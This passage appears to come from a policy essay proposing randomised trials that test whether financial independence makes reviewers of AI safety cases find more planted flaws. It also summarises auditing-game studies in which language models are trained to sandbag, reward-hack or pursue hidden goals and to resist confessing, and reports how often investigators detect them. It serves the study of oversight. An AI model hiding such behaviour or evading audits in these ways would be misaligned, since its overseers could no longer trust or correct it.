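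Journals face the same trade-off between expertise and independence as AI auditing. *An Algorithm to Determine Peer-Reviewers* calls it a paradox that many of the best-qualified referees necessarily have conflicts of interest. It concludes that no algorithm can yet accurately identify social and political conflicts.

The graph is useful for choosing a second reviewer whose ties differ from the first one's. For example, Anthropic might want someone to check METR's work on monitoring. Redwood's staff know the subject, but they did this kind of test with METR in October, so the two groups may overlook the same attacks. A university security team with its own methods and different funders would need longer to learn Anthropic's systems but would probably be more likely to find what METR had missed.

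## Planted flaws: how to measure whether independence improves review

A dependency graph can show that a reviewer's parent company does business with a developer, but not how many flaws the reviewer would miss as a result. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in a safety case, giving it to reviewers with different ties to the developer, and counting the flaws each group reports.

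Medical researchers have tested journal reviewers this way since at least the 1990s, and AI researchers now train hidden bad behaviour into language models to test whether investigators can find it. None of these experiments seems to have compared reviewers paid by the developer with reviewers paid by someone else. A trial with about 100 reviewers could detect a difference between the two groups if it is fairly large.

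### Why plant flaws?

METR's issue counts don't show how many flaws it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety case. If researchers plant eight flaws in a safety case and a reviewer reports two of them, the researchers know that the reviewer missed six.

In the chatbot example, the planted flaws might include these:

| Planted flaw | How a reviewer could notice it | What fixing it would cost the developer |
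|---|---|---|
| The test results come from an earlier version of the model | The version number in the test report is out of date | A lot, because it must rerun the tests |
| The red lines omit a task that the consulted experts listed | The consultation report mentions the task | A lot, because it must test the task and may have to delay release |
| The text says that ten testers found nothing, but only nine replied | The appendix contains nine replies | Little, because it can correct a sentence |
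| The text allows for a year of better prompting without estimating the effect | No calculation supports the margin | Something in between |

The researchers also need versions without planted flaws, so that they can count false alarms. The number of flaws found is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who objected to every paragraph would find them all.

### What journal reviewers find

In a test run by the BMJ, Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of its reviewers. The 221 reports they got back mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. No reviewer found more than five, and 16 per cent found none, according to an article in the BMJ.

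The trial compared ways of organising peer review. Some reviewers did not see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 faults, and the differences were not statistically significant. But reviewers who did not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.3 to 1.0). Knowing who wrote a paper may therefore change a reviewer's verdict without changing how many faults they find, so a trial on safety cases should record both.

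*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent.

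Two of the three groups received training after the first paper, one face to face and one from a self-taught package. Both then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but this advantage was no longer apparent after six months, according to a summary published by ASAPbio, a nonprofit concerned with scientific publishing. Schroter and colleagues describe the effects of training as small.

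Some errors were much easier to find than others. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of randomising patients was biased, about twice the average rate for major errors. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such variation in difficulty is enough to make separate reviewers miss the same flaws.

Journal reviewers normally have no part in writing a paper and take no money from its authors, so they already have much of the independence that people want from reviewers of AI safety cases. Yet in the journal trials they missed about 70 per cent of the planted errors. Safety case reviewers may well do better, since some have spent weeks or months on a single case. But the trials are a reason not to assume that an outsider with no stake in the result will find most of the problems.

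*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* collected 22 randomised trials from medical journals, which tested training, checklists, extra statistical reviewers, open and blinded review, and ways to speed up the process. None of these categories involves changing who pays the reviewer, so the trials can't show whether a financial tie would have made the reviewers worse.

### Hidden behaviour in AI models

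In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting the scoring method). With only four teams, skill or luck could easily explain why one failed.

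*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. One team had to work out which of five models their opponents had trained to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. The team spent 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly. It detected one of the two sandbagging models, a rate of 50 per cent, but also wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

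The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. The added access, the extra time, or both may have helped. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models are not enough to estimate detection rates.

*AuditBench*, the main successor from 2026, avoids the shortage of teams by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

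| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI system that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus "honesty steering", which adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more truthful | 22.3% |

Honesty steering made things worse because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Other tools for looking inside a model helped with some models but did less well overall than the best prompting methods. This suggests that seeing more of a model won't necessarily help evaluators with near-employee access find more flaws. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

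These games test access and technique. They don't vary who hired the investigators or whether an unwelcome finding would lose them their next contract. An AI agent has no career to protect, and Taylor and colleagues' team had an incentive to expose the sandbagging models because that was how it could win.

### Studies of independent software checking

Software engineers have studied independence more directly. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a separate team checks software while others develop it. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports a NASA-funded experiment in which two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an IV&V team. The group with the IV&V team found errors earlier, removed them faster and produced a more robust program.

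James Arthur, who worked on the experiment, later described it in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000). Both groups checked their software, but only one had independent checkers. That group found errors a full phase of development earlier and needed half the effort to remove them.

This comes close to the right comparison, but there was only one group on each side. If the group with the IV&V team also had better programmers, the results would look the same. A statistical test on the individual errors can't solve this problem, because all the errors on one side come from the same people. The IV&V team also seems to have been added to its group, so the extra staff might have helped even without being independent. Arthur and Nance openly advocate IV&V, and the subtitle of their paper calls doing without independence "a recipe for failure".

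*A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, an earlier study at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reached the opposite conclusion. Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory used IV&V on two medium-sized projects, compared them with two similar past projects, and found that IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. Two projects on each side are hardly more conclusive than one, and the older projects may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

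Other studies changed something else along with independence, or did not vary independence at all. In 1992 the same laboratory gave functional testing to an independent team and also merged two rounds of testing into one, as Coon describes in *Improving the Software Testing Process*. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of the two changes. For *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, NASA researchers planted errors in the software of a prototype Mars rover, but they compared three kinds of checking tool with ordinary testing.

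Timing may matter as much as independence. Arthur and Nance cite estimates by Radatz that independent verification and validation recovers 92 to 180 per cent of its cost if it starts at the requirements stage, but only 20 to 28 per cent if it starts at the coding stage. An independent reviewer who starts late could therefore look worse than an internal one who was there from the beginning.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people review safety cases with planted flaws. The nearest study, by Yu and colleagues, used language models as reviewers.

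### The missing trial

A trial of financial independence would have to keep everything else about the reviewers as similar as possible. It could work like this:

1. Researchers take several safety cases and plant flaws in some of them. Experts who will not take part in the trial confirm that each planted flaw really weakens the argument.
2. The researchers recruit people with similar experience. Everyone gets the same documents, the same answers to questions, the same number of hours and the same fee.
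3. A random draw puts half of the reviewers on developer-paid terms. The developer pays them, reads their reports, and decides whom to hire for a second, larger job.
4. The other half work on pool-paid terms. A common fund pays them and awards the second job by lottery.
5. Scorers who don't know which terms a reviewer had compare each report with the list of planted flaws. They also judge whether the reviewer's other objections are valid.
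6. Each reviewer then answers a confidential question about any problems that he or she noticed but left out of the report.

The trial needs the second job because real developers have a lot of influence over reviewers' future work. If the developer paid a fixed fee once and never dealt with the reviewer again, the reviewer would have little reason to please it.

The confidential question distinguishes reviewers who did not see a flaw from reviewers who saw it and kept quiet. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test pilot's slow response, so training them to find more problems would not have helped the agency. Some reviewers may not admit to leaving things out, but even partial answers would be useful.

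The flaws should also differ in how serious their consequences would be for the developer. If developer-paid reviewers are lenient toward their client, they should do worse than other reviewers mainly on flaws that could delay a release, and nearly as well on a miscount that takes a minute to correct. If they do worse on both kinds, they are probably making less effort in general.

Equal access makes the comparison fair but a little artificial, because a developer might tell its own contractor things it would not tell a stranger. That extra information could make up for some of the contractor's bias, but the trial would measure only the effect of the payment terms. A government choosing between the two systems would also need to know how much access each type of reviewer gets in practice.

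Under the developer-paid terms, the developer both pays the reviewer and decides whether to rehire them, so researchers could not tell which of the two affected the review. Gujarat's reform had a similar problem on a larger scale. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding one group that the developer pays but cannot rehire, and another that the fund pays but the developer can rehire. They would then need about twice as many reviewers to compare any two of the four groups with the same precision.

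The same data would show whether reviewers miss the same flaws. Researchers could calculate the share of reviewers who missed each flaw, which is Eckhardt and Lee's θ, and see how much that share varies between flaws.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose that developer-paid reviewers find 40 per cent of the planted flaws and pool-paid reviewers find 55 per cent. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. They also want no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If every judgment about a flaw were independent of the others, each arm of the trial would need

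(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170 judgments.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false announcements and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because of the division, a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgments to detect.

But one reviewer's judgments are not independent of each other. A careful reviewer who finds the first flaw is more likely than average to find the second, so eight judgments from one person contain less information than eight judgments from eight people. If the correlation within a reviewer is 0.2 and each reviewer sees eight flaws, the trial needs more judgments by a factor of

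1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4.

That makes 170 × 2.4 = 408 judgments per arm, or 51 reviewers with eight flaws each.

The 0.2 is an assumption, but Schroter's trial offers a rough check. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper on problems in peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper, so the variance was about 3.6. It would have been about 1.8 if the nine errors had been equally hard to find and each reviewer's findings independent. The excess implies a correlation of about 0.12. Since some errors were easier than others, the true figure was probably higher, perhaps 0.18 if detection rates for individual errors typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points. A value of 0.2 therefore seems sensible, though the researchers should check it in a pilot.

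| Detection rates to tell apart | Independent judgments per arm | Reviewers per arm, with eight flaws each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 55% | about 170 | about 51 |
| 30% and 45% | about 160 | about 48 |
| 40% and 50% | about 385 | about 115 |
| 40% and 45% | about 1,530 | about 460 |

The trial would need to be about the same size if safety-case reviewers are no better than the BMJ's, as in the second row. Its size depends far more on the difference it is meant to detect. With 51 reviewers per arm, a trial that found no difference would still have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 points in either direction, so it could rule out a very large effect of payment but not a moderate one.

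Planting more flaws would only slightly reduce the number of reviewers needed. With 16 flaws per reviewer, each arm would still need about 43 reviewers, and with an unlimited number of flaws it would need at least 34.

Finding 102 suitable people would be the hardest part. If they replied at the same rate as Godlee's reviewers, the researchers would have to invite nearly 200. METR is too small to supply more than a fraction of them, so most participants would have to be safety engineers, security testers or university researchers. Their results might not apply to specialist evaluators, who may be more skilled but also depend more on developers for future work.

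Money should be less of an obstacle. If each reviewer worked for a week and earned $6,000, the fees would come to about $600,000, plus the cost of the second jobs. METR alone has recently raised far more than that from donors.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in a letter to Times Higher Education that artificial studies of peer review "strip the process of its social context". She added that such studies tend to confirm what their designers already believed. Her objection partly applies here, because the social context includes the pressure on a reviewer who wants more work from a developer. The second job would recreate some of that context, but not years of working alongside the developer's staff.

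Reviewers may also find planted flaws easier or harder to spot than real ones. An inserted sentence might clash with the rest of the document, making it easier to notice. The developer's own checks have usually removed the most obvious real flaws. There is little evidence on how the two compare. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials. That is close to the 25 to 33 per cent of errors that reviewers found in the planted-error trials, but failing to report a detail is a different kind of fault from using a bad method.

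The way researchers plant a flaw can greatly affect how often investigators find it. In *AuditBench*, the investigating agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 hidden behaviours. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from examples and then had tougher training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind best represents future frontier models.

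Planted changes do not always create real flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to make small changes meant to spoil the design of real machine learning experiments, typically altering about 2 per cent of the text. Other models then had to choose the sounder of the original and altered versions. Every pair had passed several automated checks, but when people checked a sample, they estimated that only 86 per cent of the pairs were valid.

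Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9 per cent of pairs, where a pair counted as correct only if it gave the right answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The practical maximum was about 90 per cent, because even a perfect judge would have to guess on the invalid pairs. Opus 5 had an advantage over someone reviewing a safety case, because it could compare the flawed version with the original. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often preferred a flawed design because it was more specific or more open about a weakness. Human reviewers could make the same mistake if a safety case admits a serious problem without solving it.

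Researchers who need realistic flaws could start with *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories. They could also reintroduce mistakes that developers have corrected. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on Opus 4 would make a good test, because the company believed it until METR asked for details. The researchers would have to disguise the example, since many reviewers will have read about it.

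Neither source contains flaws that nobody has thought of yet, which may be the most dangerous ones in frontier AI. A trial can partly compensate by crediting valid objections that are not on the list of planted flaws. But scorers who share the reviewers' blind spots will not recognise what the reviewers missed.

These doubts affect the detection rates more than the comparison between the two groups. If planted flaws are unusually easy to find, both groups will find more of them than they would real flaws, but pool-paid reviewers may still do better by a similar margin. The comparison would mislead if payment affected how reviewers treat real flaws but not planted ones. This could happen if reviewers guess that a flaw is a test, because they then have a good reason to report it whoever is paying. The researchers should therefore tell participants that they are in a study of review quality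 without explaining what differs between the groups, and include some safety cases with no planted flaws.

Even a very realistic trial would miss some benefits of review. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) warns against judging checkers only by the number of problems they find, and says their greatest value comes from their interaction with developers. The Air Force thought that a capable checking team led developers to do better work, a benefit that counting planted flaws would not measure.

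Regulators could keep using the method after the trial by planting a few flaws in a small share of real reviews and removing them before anyone relies on the safety case. They could pay reviewers a bonus for each planted flaw they find, much as the Gujarat scheme paid auditors for accurate readings. Reviewers might look mainly for the kinds of flaw that regulators usually plant, so regulators would have to keep changing the kinds they use.
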